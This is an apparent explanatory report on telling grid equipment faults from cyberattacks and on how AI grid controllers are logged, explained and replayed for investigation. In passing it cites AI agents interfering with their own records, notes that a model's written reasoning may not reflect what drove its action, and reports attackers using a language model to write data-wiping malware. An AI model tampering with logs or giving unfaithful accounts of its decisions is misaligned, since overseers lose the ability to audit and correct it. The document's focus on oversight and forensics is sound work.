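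Software built to operate grid equipment is much better evidence of an attack than a general-purpose program like BlackEnergy, because an ordinary controller fault wouldn't install it. Investigators still have to connect its commands to the breakers that opened. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (August 2017) still described the malware as "reportedly used" in the attack. A year later, Slowik listed how the intruders got into the control network as one of the critical questions still unanswered. Investigators could be confident there had been an attack without knowing every step of it.

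### A login from Russia

In November 2011 a water pump failed at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District, a small utility in Illinois, in a case that involved no AI. A repairman found in the logs a connection from a Russian internet address under the name Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the utility's SCADA system. The utility reported this to a state agency, and on 10 November the state's terrorism and intelligence centre issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". According to RFE/RL, the theory was that hackers had stolen customers' passwords from the contractor's company and used them to burn out the pump.

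Mimlitz had logged in from Russia himself. The Associated Press (2011) reported that he was there on a family holiday in June when someone at the utility phoned and asked him to look at some data. He gave his advice but didn't mention where he was. The pump failed five months later, and nobody asked him about the login before the story of a Russian attack reached the press.

ICS-CERT learned of the state's report on 16 November. It could not confirm an intrusion from the log file it received, so it sent a team to interview staff, inspect the equipment and examine the network and system logs with the FBI. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published a week later, found no evidence of an intrusion, of stolen credentials or of malicious traffic from abroad. Nobody yet knew why the pump had failed. In its December newsletter, ICS-CERT (2011) added that an independent inspector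 had found physical and mechanical problems that had developed over time.

Several checks changed the conclusion, and the simplest was to ask the account's owner. A login from a foreign address under a valid account is suspicious. But a login five months before the failure is much weaker evidence than one just before the harmful command, as in the Bayesian example, unless something connects the earlier login to the failure. The many news stories added no evidence because they all relied on the same leaked report.

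### Malware without a link to the outage

The cause of the Mumbai outage was never settled as clearly. On 12 October 2020, a power failure stopped trains and cut electricity to much of the city. Neither side in the later dispute over the cause blamed an AI controller. In February 2021 the security company Recorded Future reported that a group linked to China had targeted organisations in India's power sector, including the centres that coordinate its grid. The company had observed network traffic from outside, and it said a connection to the Mumbai outage was unsubstantiated.

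The home minister of Maharashtra, Mumbai's state, then said that an inquiry by the state's cyber police pointed to possible sabotage. India's federal power minister attributed the outage to human error and said there was no evidence that a cyberattack caused it. Evidence of an intrusion didn't settle the matter, because intruders could have been in the sector's networks while an unrelated mistake cut off the city. To link the intruders to the outage, an investigator would need a harmful command or a changed setting that came from their access and whose timing fits the sequence of line disconnections.

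A 2016 report about an electric utility in Vermont jumped to a similar conclusion. Fortune (2017) describes how US officials tipped off the Washington Post before investigators knew what had happened at Burlington Electric. The malicious software on an employee's laptop turned out to be a common program that was probably unrelated to the suspected Russian campaign. A search for malware in a large company may well find some, so finding it after an outage doesn't prove that it caused the outage.

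### A turbine failure that looked like a contractor's mistake

On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and two combined heat and power plants in Poland. The equipment they damaged was conventional. The national computer-emergency team investigated the attacks and published two detailed reports in 2026.

At the smaller of the two plants, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at around 7:00. Maintenance was under way, so the plant's staff assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks that day, according to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

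That was a reasonable use of a starting probability. If the illustrative 2% for an attack rises to 20%, and the probabilities of the other two explanations fall in proportion, the same harmful command raises the probability of an attack to 68% instead of 15%. The plant's staff lacked the information that justified the change. If an AI controller had been running the turbine, they might have blamed it as readily as they blamed the contractor.

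Confirming the suspicion took more than three months, because most of the obvious records were gone:

- The controllers that had stopped the turbine held no useful logs. Staff had reset them and reloaded backups to get the plant running, which also deleted the logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them.
- The device through which the attacker had entered the plant's network no longer started. The attacker had damaged it, and a laboratory examination recovered no data.
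- A firewall at the wind farm where the attack had begun had lost its logs when the attacker reset it.
- A router at the wind farm had also been through a reset, but its older software kept a record of logins that survived.

Investigators worked backwards from the stopped turbine. They first suspected that the damaged device had been open to the internet, but ruled that out. They learned that it was on a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with power plants. They traced the attacker from the wind farm to the plant by matching times in the mobile operator's logs with times in the plant's own network records. Those records also showed that the attacker had been exploring the plant's network since 18 December and was still there when staff began repairs.

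Investigators reconstructed a cyberattack on a Polish heat plant using the mobile operator's records and the one router that kept its logs. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* credits the router, but CERT Polska's account gives at least as much weight to the operator's records. The attacker could reset a router but apparently couldn't reach those records.

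CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes damaged controllers at the wind and solar farms with altered software, which gave a version number that none of the affected sites had installed. A defect in the original software could also have made the controllers restart endlessly, but it wouldn't have changed the version number. The manufacturer independently confirmed how the attack had worked.

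The consequences were smaller than some early statements suggested. The Record quotes a senior minister as saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, but the wind and solar farms kept generating after the attackers cut off remote communication. CERT Polska reports that even losing all 30 farms would not have made the Polish grid unstable at the time. The larger heat and power plant, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, blocked the software meant to destroy its data.

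It is harder to establish who carried out the attack than whether there was one. In January, CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers overlapped with those of a group that security companies call Static Tundra. It also found similarities with the tools of another group, Sandworm, but considered them too weak to show that Sandworm took part. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* nevertheless describes the January report as dealing with an attack attributed to Sandworm. According to The Record, the attack was formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July, while the follow-up report did not say who had attacked the smaller plant.

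According to the January report, the attackers probably used a language model to write most of the program that destroyed data at the manufacturer. Investigators often compare a program's style with that of programs used in earlier attacks, but this one had no distinctive features, so CERT Polska could not use it to identify anyone.

### Classifying faults and attacks automatically

Specialists took months to explain one stopped turbine, so software that sorts events into faults and attacks would be useful. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) surveys several approaches. Some programs learn from labelled examples, while others learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. A third group combines learning with the physics of the grid. According to the survey, attackers can also make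 a learned detector give the wrong answer by slightly changing the measurements.

These programs can only output classes that their designers defined. The survey's list of threats includes false data, manipulated demand, altered software, disrupted communications and market manipulation. All of them require an adversary, so the list leaves out controllers that fail on their own.

A widely used dataset, released in 2014 by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has a similar gap. It covers 37 scenarios on a small test grid, with measurements from four PMUs and entries from equipment and security logs. Twenty-eight scenarios are attacks, eight are natural events (short circuits and line maintenance) and one is normal operation. In none of them does a controller's own policy choose a harmful command, so a program trained only on this dataset would have to classify such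 an event as an attack, a natural event or normal operation.

If the investigator in the Bayesian example leaves out the controller and considers only a network failure or an attack, the products are 0.018 and 0.010. The probability of an attack then rises from 15% to 36%, although the evidence is the same. A classifier without a class for controller faults can make the same error, and a high accuracy score wouldn't reveal it if the test data had no controller faults either.

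Accuracy scores can also hide poor performance on unfamiliar events. Researchers often mix their samples together and hold some back for testing, so the program may be tested on moments from the same events it learned from. A harder test would keep whole types of event, or a whole grid, out of the training data. Because real attacks are so rare, most of a program's alarms can be false even when its score is good. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time for both attacks and other events, and a grid has 1,000 disturbances, of which two are attacks. The program will probably catch both, but it will also label about 50 ordinary disturbances as attacks.

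A classifier for grids with AI controllers would need examples of input, policy and execution faults, which engineers could produce safely on a test grid. It would also need to be able to answer "unknown", so that an event unlike its training data goes to a person instead of being assigned to the nearest class.

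## What must be recorded to trace an AI controller's actions?

CERT Polska could explain the stopped turbine because a mobile operator had kept logs that the attacker couldn't reach. Missing recordings kept the panel in Spain from explaining some disconnections. An AI controller makes such gaps more likely, because the readings and internal values behind a command may be stored only in its memory until the next decision overwrites them.

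### One voltage command

Suppose the capacitor bank at the 400-kilovolt substation has just connected, even though the true voltage was 416 kilovolts. The controller needs human approval, so an operator accepted the command first. The table lists the minimum the grid company should have recorded about this decision. The entries are invented.

| What to record | Example entry | What it can reveal |
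|---|---|---|
| Data as received, with quality flags | 385 kV, flagged "good", received at 15:02:06.0 | An input fault, if an independent instrument disagrees |
| Model and settings version | Hash of the model file, target of 400 kV, human-approved mode | A policy fault that arrived with an update |
| Internal state | Bank and reactor both off, last switching at 11:40 | Why the same reading led to different commands on two days |
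| Chosen command | Connect the capacitor bank, 15:02:06.2 | A policy fault, if the data were correct |
| Safety-check result | Passed, because 385 kV is below the 410 kV limit | A check that shared the controller's input fault |
| Human approval | Accepted at 15:02:09.1, after 2.3 seconds on screen | Whether the operator could have noticed the problem |
| Command sent | Close the capacitor switch, 15:02:09.3 | An execution fault, if it differs from the chosen command |
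| Equipment response | Capacitor switch closed at 15:02:10.4 | An execution fault, if another switch moved or none did |
| Synchronised time | Clock error below 1 millisecond, for every entry | Whether the events happened in this order |

Here the chosen command, the command sent and the switch that moved all agree. But the controller received a reading of 385 kilovolts when a nearby PMU measured 416, so the investigator has found an input fault.

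The record must contain the values the controller received. The control centre's archive is a poor substitute because other software may have filled a gap or corrected an error there after the controller acted. If software cleans the readings before the controller receives them, the record must include the values from both before and after cleaning. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether the instrument or the cleaning software was wrong.

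SCADA equipment can also attach a quality flag to a reading, such as "good", "old" or "estimated". If the frozen reading had been flagged "old" and the policy had used it anyway, the policy would share the fault. Because the reading was flagged "good", the investigator should look first at the instrument and the data link.

The internal state is whatever the controller carries over from earlier decisions. For example, the battery controller that corrects its command in steps subtracts 30 Mvar from its previous command for each kilovolt the voltage is too high. When the voltage is 2 kilovolts too high, a previous command of −60 Mvar becomes −120 Mvar. If the previous command was +100 Mvar, the new one is +40 Mvar, and the plant supplies reactive power even though the voltage is too high. Both commands follow the policy exactly. An investigator who has the voltage and the new command, but not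 the previous command, can't tell whether +40 Mvar was a fault. A neural network with memory may carry over hundreds of such numbers. If the software makes random choices, the record must also include its seed, the number from which it generates them.

A hash of the model file is better evidence of which model was running than a version number, since somebody can change the file without changing its number. Settings should also be recorded, because a new voltage target can alter a command as much as a new model can. Controllers built on language models have more parts to track. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness that turns the model's outputs into actions, and a scaffold that gives it access to tools and memory. The harness may also contain steps where a person has to approve an action. A supplier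 could remove one of these steps without changing the model, so each part needs its own version record.

An approval record should include what the operator saw. In the example, the screen displayed 385 kilovolts, so the operator's acceptance shows only that the command suited a false reading. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies preparing for the EU's AI Act that an organisational chart does not prove human oversight. Better evidence includes the reviewer's name and authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

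Controllers can also cause harm by failing to act. If the voltage is rising and the controller leaves the reactor disconnected, no command passes through SCADA and no switch moves. The grid company therefore needs to log every decision, including decisions to wait.

### What grid recorders capture

Grid companies already record in great detail how equipment responds. A digital fault recorder samples voltage and current thousands of times a second and saves a few seconds of data when a measurement crosses a set limit. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) record continuously but in less detail. NERC has long had a recording standard for the grid, PRC-002. It wrote a separate standard, PRC-028-1, for inverter-based plants because adding them to PRC-002 might have confused the industry, according to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024).

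The new standard, NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources*, requires plant owners to have the following records.

| Record | Contents | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of events | Positions of the main circuit breakers, plus fault codes, alarms and ride-through status from the inverters | For inverters, when one rides through a disturbance or disconnects |
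| Fault recording | Voltage, current and power at the main transformer and on the plant's internal feeders | When triggered, for at least 2 seconds, with 64 samples in each cycle of the alternating current |
| Dynamic disturbance recording | Voltage, current, power and frequency at the main transformer | Continuously, 60 times a second |

An inverter "rides through" a disturbance if it stays connected until the voltage or frequency recovers. Inverters in service before the standard took effect must provide fault codes and alarms only if they can.

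A triggered recording can start too late to show the cause. The standard requires at least two cycles of data from before the trigger, which is about 33 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid. In the example, the capacitor bank connects at 15:02:10.4 and the voltage crosses 420 kilovolts at 15:02:10.7. If the high voltage triggered a recorder with the minimum setting, the recording would begin at about 15:02:10.67, more than a quarter of a second after the switching and more than four seconds after the controller's decision. A continuous recording would show the voltage jump at 15:02:10.4, and an event record would show the breaker closing, but neither would contain the false reading of 385 kilovolts.

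Clock accuracy also limits what investigators can learn. Most devices must keep within 1 millisecond of standard time, but the limit for individual inverters is 100 milliseconds. Two inverters could therefore both comply while their clocks differed by 200 milliseconds, long enough to reverse the apparent order of events in a fast cascade.

*Disturbance Monitoring Requirements in IEEE 2800-2022 and NERC Reliability Std PRC-028* (Patel, 2024) compares these rules with IEEE 2800, a technical standard from the engineers' association IEEE. IEEE 2800 requires much more accurate clocks, to within 1 microsecond for plant-level recorders and 100 microseconds for inverters. It also requires SCADA data and fault recordings from the inverters, whereas NERC accepts recordings from the feeders that connect groups of inverters. But IEEE 2800 is meant for future plants, while NERC's rule also covers existing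 ones, where it can be difficult to distribute an accurate clock signal.

Neither standard requires continuous recordings from individual inverters. This could matter in a case like Badajoz, where investigators wanted to know whether an oscillation began in the plant-wide controller or the inverters. If the voltage and frequency had stayed within normal limits, an oscillation might not have triggered the fault recorders. The continuous record would show the plant's total output swinging, but not which component started the oscillation.

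NERC wrote its rule to check how plants ride through disturbances and to validate simulation models. The rule doesn't mention the values a controller received, the command it chose or its software version. A plant could comply fully and still have no evidence to distinguish a policy fault from an input fault.

Many plants may not yet have even the required records. Ianni, in *PRC-028 & PRC-029 IPs and Data Submittals*, gives 1 April 2025 as the rule's start date but describes phased deadlines for compliance. PolicyRisk's *FERC Updates Rules to Keep Solar and Wind from Grid Glitches*, a third-party summary, puts the last deadline for the recording equipment at 2030. IEEE working-group minutes from 2024, which do not mention AI, describe a case from before the rule took effect. Southern Utah had a loss of more than 900 megawatts after a fault that protection devices had cleared normally. That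 figure came from SCADA data taken every 4 seconds, and the grid company and plant owners did not have sufficient data and models for all the plants.

Engineers already build recorders into some grid controllers. In earlier minutes from IEEE (2023), an engineer points out that most static VAR compensators, which adjust reactive power quickly to steady the voltage, have a fault recorder in their control system that can capture both the control signals and the electrical result. Another engineer at the meeting wanted inverters to record internally too, in the kind of standard file format that protection devices already use. An AI controller would need to record more fields, but engineers could start from the same design.

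### What European law adds

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and events needed to monitor the system in use.

Article 12 specifies the purpose of the logs but mostly leaves the fields open. It lists minimum fields for certain biometric systems, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, but none for grid control. A supplier might log only commands and alarms and argue that this is enough to monitor the system, which would leave an investigator without the voltage reading behind each command. The grid company could use the table for the capacitor bank as a specification, but it would have to write it into a contract.

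Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. If the supplier runs the software on its own servers, the grid company may control few of these logs. According to datenschutz-notizen, a German data-protection blog, the supplier must also keep logs for at least six months and tell users how to collect them properly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty will not apply before 2 December 2027.

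Six months is much longer than the 20 days for which NERC requires plant data to remain retrievable. Owners have 15 days to answer a request, unless the requester grants more time. Twenty days is enough for an obvious disturbance if somebody asks promptly, but too short for a fault that people recognise late. GE's engineers, for example, needed about eight weeks to find the defect in FirstEnergy's alarm software. Even six months can be too short for an attack, since the intruders in Ukraine began preparing as early as 19 months before the outage.

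### How much storage it takes

A full record of one decision might take 40 kilobytes, assuming it holds 5,000 numbers of 8 bytes each. A controller that monitors a whole region could need much more. The table compares a controller that decides every 4 seconds, as often as some SCADA data arrives, with one that decides every 20 milliseconds.

| | One decision every 4 seconds | One decision every 20 milliseconds |
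|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 21,600 | 4,320,000 |
| Storage for a day | 864 MB | 173 GB |
| Storage for 183 days | about 158 GB | about 32 TB |

An ordinary laptop could hold six months of the slower controller's records. The faster controller's records would fill a few large hard drives, and keeping a second copy elsewhere would double that. A hundred fast controllers would need about 3,200 terabytes. Storing that much would be a serious project for a grid company, though not unusual for a data centre.

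Moving the data is also feasible. One fast controller that records 40 kilobytes every 20 milliseconds produces 16 megabits a second. NIST, the US standards institute, built a research pipeline for inverter and phasor data that carries 400 megabits a second, 25 times that rate, and aligns measurements from several sites in time. However, the pipeline runs on a laboratory network, so it is of little use for estimating what a grid company would spend to connect remote substations.

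### Recording only around an event

A grid company can save storage space by recording the way a fault recorder does. The controller writes full records to a buffer that overwrites its oldest entries, and a trigger such as high voltage preserves the buffer's contents.

This works well for sudden failures but can discard the start of a slow one. If the buffer holds ten minutes and the voltage reading froze an hour ago, the investigator finds ten minutes of the same number. The buffer has already overwritten the record from the moment the reading froze, which might have shown that a technician was working on the instrument. In Spain, the voltage had begun to vary more widely two hours before the collapse.

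The trigger can also fail if it relies on the same frozen reading as the controller, because it then never detects the high voltage and preserves nothing. It should use an independent instrument, and operators should be able to set it off by hand.

Recording only when a trigger is set off also leaves investigators without data from uneventful days. Suppose the controller had connected the capacitor bank on 20 earlier afternoons when the voltage was already high, and each time a cloud or a rise in demand had prevented harm. Those decisions would point to a lasting fault in its policy, but none of them would have set off the trigger.

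One compromise is to keep a short entry for every decision and the full record for only a few days. A short entry of 400 bytes can hold the time, the version, the command, the safety-check result and the hash of the full record. For the fast controller, six months of short entries take about 316 gigabytes, and three days of full records take another 518. The total is less than 3% of the 32 terabytes needed to keep full records for six months.

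The drawback is that somebody has to recognise a failure within three days and preserve the full records. Staff at the Polish heat plant first blamed a contractor, so they would have had little reason to preserve them. After three days, the hash in the short entry can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but it can't recreate a lost one.

### Making later changes visible

Somebody who caused a failure may want to edit the record of it. A hash chain makes such edits visible by including the hash of each entry in the calculation for the next:

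hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is the function that calculates the hash. In this example, the hashes are shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Hash of the previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| 15:02:02, read 385 kV, wait | 90d3 | 7c1e |
| 15:02:06, read 385 kV, connect capacitor bank | 7c1e | b402 |
| 15:02:10, read 385 kV, wait | b402 | 19fa |

Suppose somebody later changes "connect capacitor bank" to "connect reactor". The hash of that entry changes from b402 to, say, e85d. The next entry still contains b402, so an investigator can see where the chain breaks.

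Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry, recalculate every later hash, and produce a chain with no breaks. The grid company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as the regulator. Suppose it does this every hour, and at 17:30 somebody rewrites the entry from 15:02. The recalculated chain no longer matches the hash that the regulator received at 16:00. A change to an entry from 17:10 could still escape notice, because the regulator has not yet received a hash that covers it.

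The chain shows that an entry changed, but it can't restore the original. Recovering the original requires a second copy in separately controlled storage, where the controller can add entries but not alter or delete them, and where the people who run the controller have no administrator access. Evidence from 2026 that AI agents have interfered with records is another reason to keep an agent from editing its own log.

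These safeguards do not ensure that an entry is accurate when it is written. If an instrument wrongly reports 385 kilovolts, the hash chain preserves the wrong reading. If an intruder has altered the controller so that it logs "connect reactor" while commanding the capacitor bank, the false entry still gets a valid hash. An investigator can expose it only by comparing the log with records from other devices, such as the SCADA equipment that passed on the command or the PMU that measured the result.

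### What researchers specify

Research on AI agents for power systems has paid little attention to such records. The review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, July 2026) found that most papers do not treat accountability as a main design goal. The papers rarely specify who is responsible for what, how the system logs an operator's override, how approvals pass from one person to another or how to make records tamper-evident.

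The review rates 14 works on power systems for how well they support auditing. It rates one as strong, 11 as partial and two as weak, based on the reviewers' own judgement. Four of the works are reviews or broad proposals, which would not normally specify a log. Without those four, the proportions are similar, with one strong, eight partial and one weak.

PowerChain received the strong rating. It automates studies of local distribution grids and represents each study as a sequence of tool calls. GAIA, a language model that advises the staff who dispatch power, received the weak rating. Many of the systems with partial support save something useful, such as a plan or the results of a calculation, but Al-Refai and colleagues argue that an investigator couldn't use these partial records to trace a request through the data and the checks to a person's approval and the final action.

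The review covers agents based on language models, most of which analyse or advise. Its findings show that a grid company can't expect to find a finished logging design in this research, but they don't cover how a commercial voltage controller keeps its logs. An agent based on a language model would also need a longer record than the voltage controller would, including the operator's request, any documents the agent retrieved and every call it made to another program.

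Al-Refai and colleagues point to vehicles as a model because automotive cybersecurity rules already require traceability for software. They expect that if no one writes a standard in advance, the first requirement for audit trails across industries will probably follow an incident.

### Cost, security and trade secrets

Grid companies may object to the cost. As well as paying for storage, they need engineers to build the recording into the control software, make sure it doesn't delay commands and keep the clocks synchronised. The expense is easier to justify if the amount recorded depends on how much the controller is allowed to do on its own. California's Genie, which reviews maintenance requests once a night and only advises, needs far fewer entries than a controller that operates switches by itself.

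Recorders sometimes fail, and the company has to decide what the controller should do when one does. NERC gives plant owners 90 days to repair a recorder or submit a plan to repair it. A controller that kept acting every 4 seconds would make almost two million unrecorded decisions in that time. The company could instead restrict the controller to giving advice until the recorder works again. Operators would then have to take over the switching, possibly on a day when the grid is hard to manage, so they would need to practise it beforehand.

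Security is a more serious objection. A complete log shows which readings the controller depends on and where the safety check sets its limits. An intruder could use it to design false data that would pass the check. The link that carries the log out of the control system could also give an intruder a way in. Companies can encrypt the log, record who opens it and use hardware that lets data travel only out of the control system. The remaining risk is one reason to send the regulator only the hashes, which disclose nothing useful about the grid.

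A hash is enough to identify the version of the model that ran, so the record doesn't have to include the model itself, which suppliers may want to protect as a trade secret. The supplier can leave a copy of each version with an independent custodian, who checks it against the hash and releases it only for an inquiry. Without this copy, investigators couldn't test a version that the supplier had deleted.

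Even if the model stays secret, a competitor with six months of inputs and commands could train another network to imitate the controller. Encrypting the record can reduce that risk if someone other than the grid company or the supplier holds the key. The supplier has a weaker case for leaving the readings and commands out of the record altogether, since the readings came from the grid company's instruments and the commands moved its switches.

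## Can explanations and replay show what the controller contributed?

A full decision record shows what an AI controller received and what it commanded, but not why the policy chose that command or whether the command caused the outage. Those last two questions are separate. Suppose a frozen reading of 385 kilovolts led the controller to connect the capacitor bank at the 400-kilovolt substation. The reading explains the choice, but if the true voltage was already rising fast enough to disconnect the wind farm, the outage would have happened without the command. A policy can also choose a command for a bad reason without causing any harm.

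Explanation methods address why the controller chose a command. To find out what difference the command made, investigators need to replay the event. They run the recorded inputs through the same controller and then through a substitute, and simulate how the grid would have responded to each controller's commands.

### Which inputs drove the command

Feature attribution divides a controller's output among its inputs. Suppose the battery plant's controller uses the voltage's deviation from its target, y, and a forecast of how far the voltage will drop in the next hour, e, both in kilovolts. Its command in Mvar is

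u = −60y + 20e

When the voltage is 2 kilovolts too high and the forecast drop is 8 kilovolts, the voltage term is −120 Mvar and the forecast term is +160 Mvar, so the command is +40 Mvar. The plant supplies reactive power although the voltage is already too high, and the forecast shows in the attribution as the reason.

The shares depend on what the analyst treats as normal. The forecast's share is 160 Mvar when the baseline is a forecast of no voltage drop. If the usual evening forecast is a drop of 6 kilovolts, only the extra 2 kilovolts count, and the share falls to 40 Mvar. Both figures are correct, so an investigator who quotes one has to state the baseline used.

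A neural network has no such simple formula, so analysts change its inputs and measure how the output responds. SHAP, a widely used method, averages each input's effect over many combinations of the others. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values among many recorded cases and measures how much worse the controller's results get. Both methods can mislead when inputs normally move together. If two instruments always show nearly the same voltage, shuffling the readings from one creates cases in which they disagree by 30 kilovolts, and the controller's response to those cases reveals little about how it behaves in normal operation.

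A plausible explanation is faithful only if it identifies what actually drove the controller's output. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test. Researchers remove the inputs or moments that the explanation marks as critical and check whether the controller's performance drops sharply. Removing the others should make little difference. An investigator can test a single command the same way. In the example, setting the forecast drop to zero changes the command from +40 to −120 Mvar, which confirms that the forecast was decisive.

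For many published explanations, engineers use a weaker check and ask whether the result makes physical sense. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP to a learned controller for industrial air compressors. After only five rounds of training, SHAP ranked the level of one compressor as the most important input and gave little weight to pressure and the forecast. The paper treats this odd ranking as possible noise and concludes that attributions are informative only once a policy is reasonably good. But an accident investigator may be examining a bad policy, and an odd ranking could be either noise or an accurate sign that the controller had learned to rely on the wrong input. The investigator can tell which only by changing the inputs and rerunning the controller.

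### A simpler copy of the policy

Engineers can also train a simple program, called a surrogate model, to imitate the controller. They can read the surrogate from top to bottom if it is a decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the inputs.

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, tried this on the simulated 14-substation grid from the power-network contests. They trained a neural network to reconfigure substations when lines were heavily loaded, then trained a decision tree on its choices. The tree picked the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states and one of the network's top three in 99.9%. The top-three match was easier to achieve because the network relied heavily on two of its 219 possible actions.

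The tree based those choices on different information. Permutation importance showed that the neural network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, especially one particular line. The tree depended mainly on which equipment was connected to which part of a substation. An engineer who used the tree to explain the network's actions would therefore often be wrong about the reason for an action, even after predicting it correctly.

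The tree was also the better controller. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulated episodes, compared with 37 for the neural network and three for doing nothing. In one episode, the network's grid failed at around step 3,700 and the tree's at around step 4,800. An investigator using the tree as a stand-in for the network would have found no failure around step 3,700.

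Dmitruka and Freivalds partly attribute the tree's success to the network's incomplete training. They present the tree as a candidate for use on a grid, with separate safety checks, and for that purpose it need not reason as the network does. If a grid company runs the tree instead of the network, an investigator can trace each command through it exactly. Their results cover only one small grid, and the tree briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit in an episode that it completed.

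### Reasons written by a language model

Agents based on language models often write out their reasoning before or after they act. A model generates this text in the same way as any other text, and the stated reason may have had no influence on the action. If an agent recommends connecting the capacitor bank "because the voltage is low", an investigator can test that reason by rerunning the agent with the voltage reading raised to 416 kilovolts. If the agent still recommends the capacitor bank, the voltage was not the deciding factor.

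Experiments of this kind show that a model's written reasoning can depend on things it never mentions. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a test in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. Models then openly corrected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. If a log shows that an agent didn't object to its own earlier mistake, that is therefore only weak evidence that the agent couldn't have recognised the mistake.

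An explanation's tone doesn't show whether it is correct either. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models write correct and incorrect numbers with the same confidence and in the same format. The paper proposes that an agent report a number only if a trusted calculation tool produced it and it passed a separate check. In the paper's test on charging electric vehicles, a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much charging demand unmet as an agent that used such a tool. The rule gives an investigator reliable numbers to check, but an agent could still quote a correct number that did not affect its decision.

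In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked small language models to find the faulty step in logs of failed agent runs. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to find the same step. For one model with seven billion parameters, the written answers identified the step in at most 14% of the shorter runs, while the probe identified it in 48%. The model's written answers improved when the researchers amplified the internal signal as it answered. They conclude that the models contain more information about the failure than their written answers show.

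That may give the models too much credit, because the probe learned from labelled examples and could have picked up superficial signs of a labelled step. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found evidence of this in a probe on a different dataset. It was right on 78% of the errors that researchers inserted, but only 31% of those that agents made on their own.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. In Xu and Gao's tests on a text-game agent, three leading models were 42 to 46 percentage points less accurate at finding the faulty step when the reasoning was deleted from the logs. These errors were also inserted deliberately, so the reasoning may reveal more about them than it would about a natural failure.

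### Replaying a decision

A replay has four steps.

1. Restore the controller on an isolated computer, with the same model, settings and internal state that it had before the event.
2. Feed it the recorded inputs and check that it reproduces the recorded command.
3. Put a substitute in its place, such as the previous software version or a simple written rule.
4. Simulate how the grid would have responded to the substitute's commands.

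The second step tests whether the replay can be trusted. One command could match by chance, especially if the controller has only three commands to choose from, so investigators should also reproduce a few hundred ordinary decisions from the same week.

The fourth step is necessary because recorded measurements reflect what the original controller did. The battery controller that training had left too weak absorbed only 32 Mvar when the voltage was 6.4 kilovolts too high. A sound controller would absorb 60 Mvar per kilovolt, so if an investigator feeds it the recorded 6.4 kilovolts, it commands the battery to absorb 384 Mvar. The grid voltage changes by 0.05 kilovolts per Mvar, so that command would drive the voltage 11.2 kilovolts below its target and make the sound controller look worse than the faulty one.

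The substitute controller would never have received a reading of 6.4 kilovolts, because its earlier commands would have kept the voltage down. The investigator should first calculate the disturbance, 6.4 + 0.05 × 32 = 8 kilovolts, and then let the substitute and the simulated grid respond to each other. The voltage then settles 2 kilovolts too high, with the plant absorbing 120 Mvar.

To measure the full effect of a false voltage reading, the investigator also has to start the replay before the reading went wrong. If the replay begins after the capacitor bank has connected, correcting the reading tests only whether the controller could have recovered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp likewise point out that once an error has changed the world, correcting an agent's history while leaving the damage in place can create a situation that would never have arisen.

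### When the replay doesn't match

Software can give different results from the same recorded inputs. Some policies choose at random among actions with almost equal scores. Calculations spread over many processors can finish in a different order and produce slightly different rounding, which is enough to reverse a close decision. A language model on a supplier's servers may also have changed since the event.

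Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that a faulty replay can pass a check that only compares replays with one another. They saved 24 states in a test environment for agents where tools failed at random. A fixed written policy then continued from each state, so no language model could add randomness. Five copies restored from the same state agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in nine cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

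The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the copies agreed because they all started from the same wrong position. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 restored runs matched the original. Five identical replays of an event show only that the replay is repeatable. An investigator has to compare the replay with the original run to check that it reproduces what happened.

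The final outcome was the same in every case, even when the steps differed. A comparison based only on whether the lights went out could miss these differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that none of the earlier replay methods they reviewed gave a measured rate of agreement with the original that suited its purpose.

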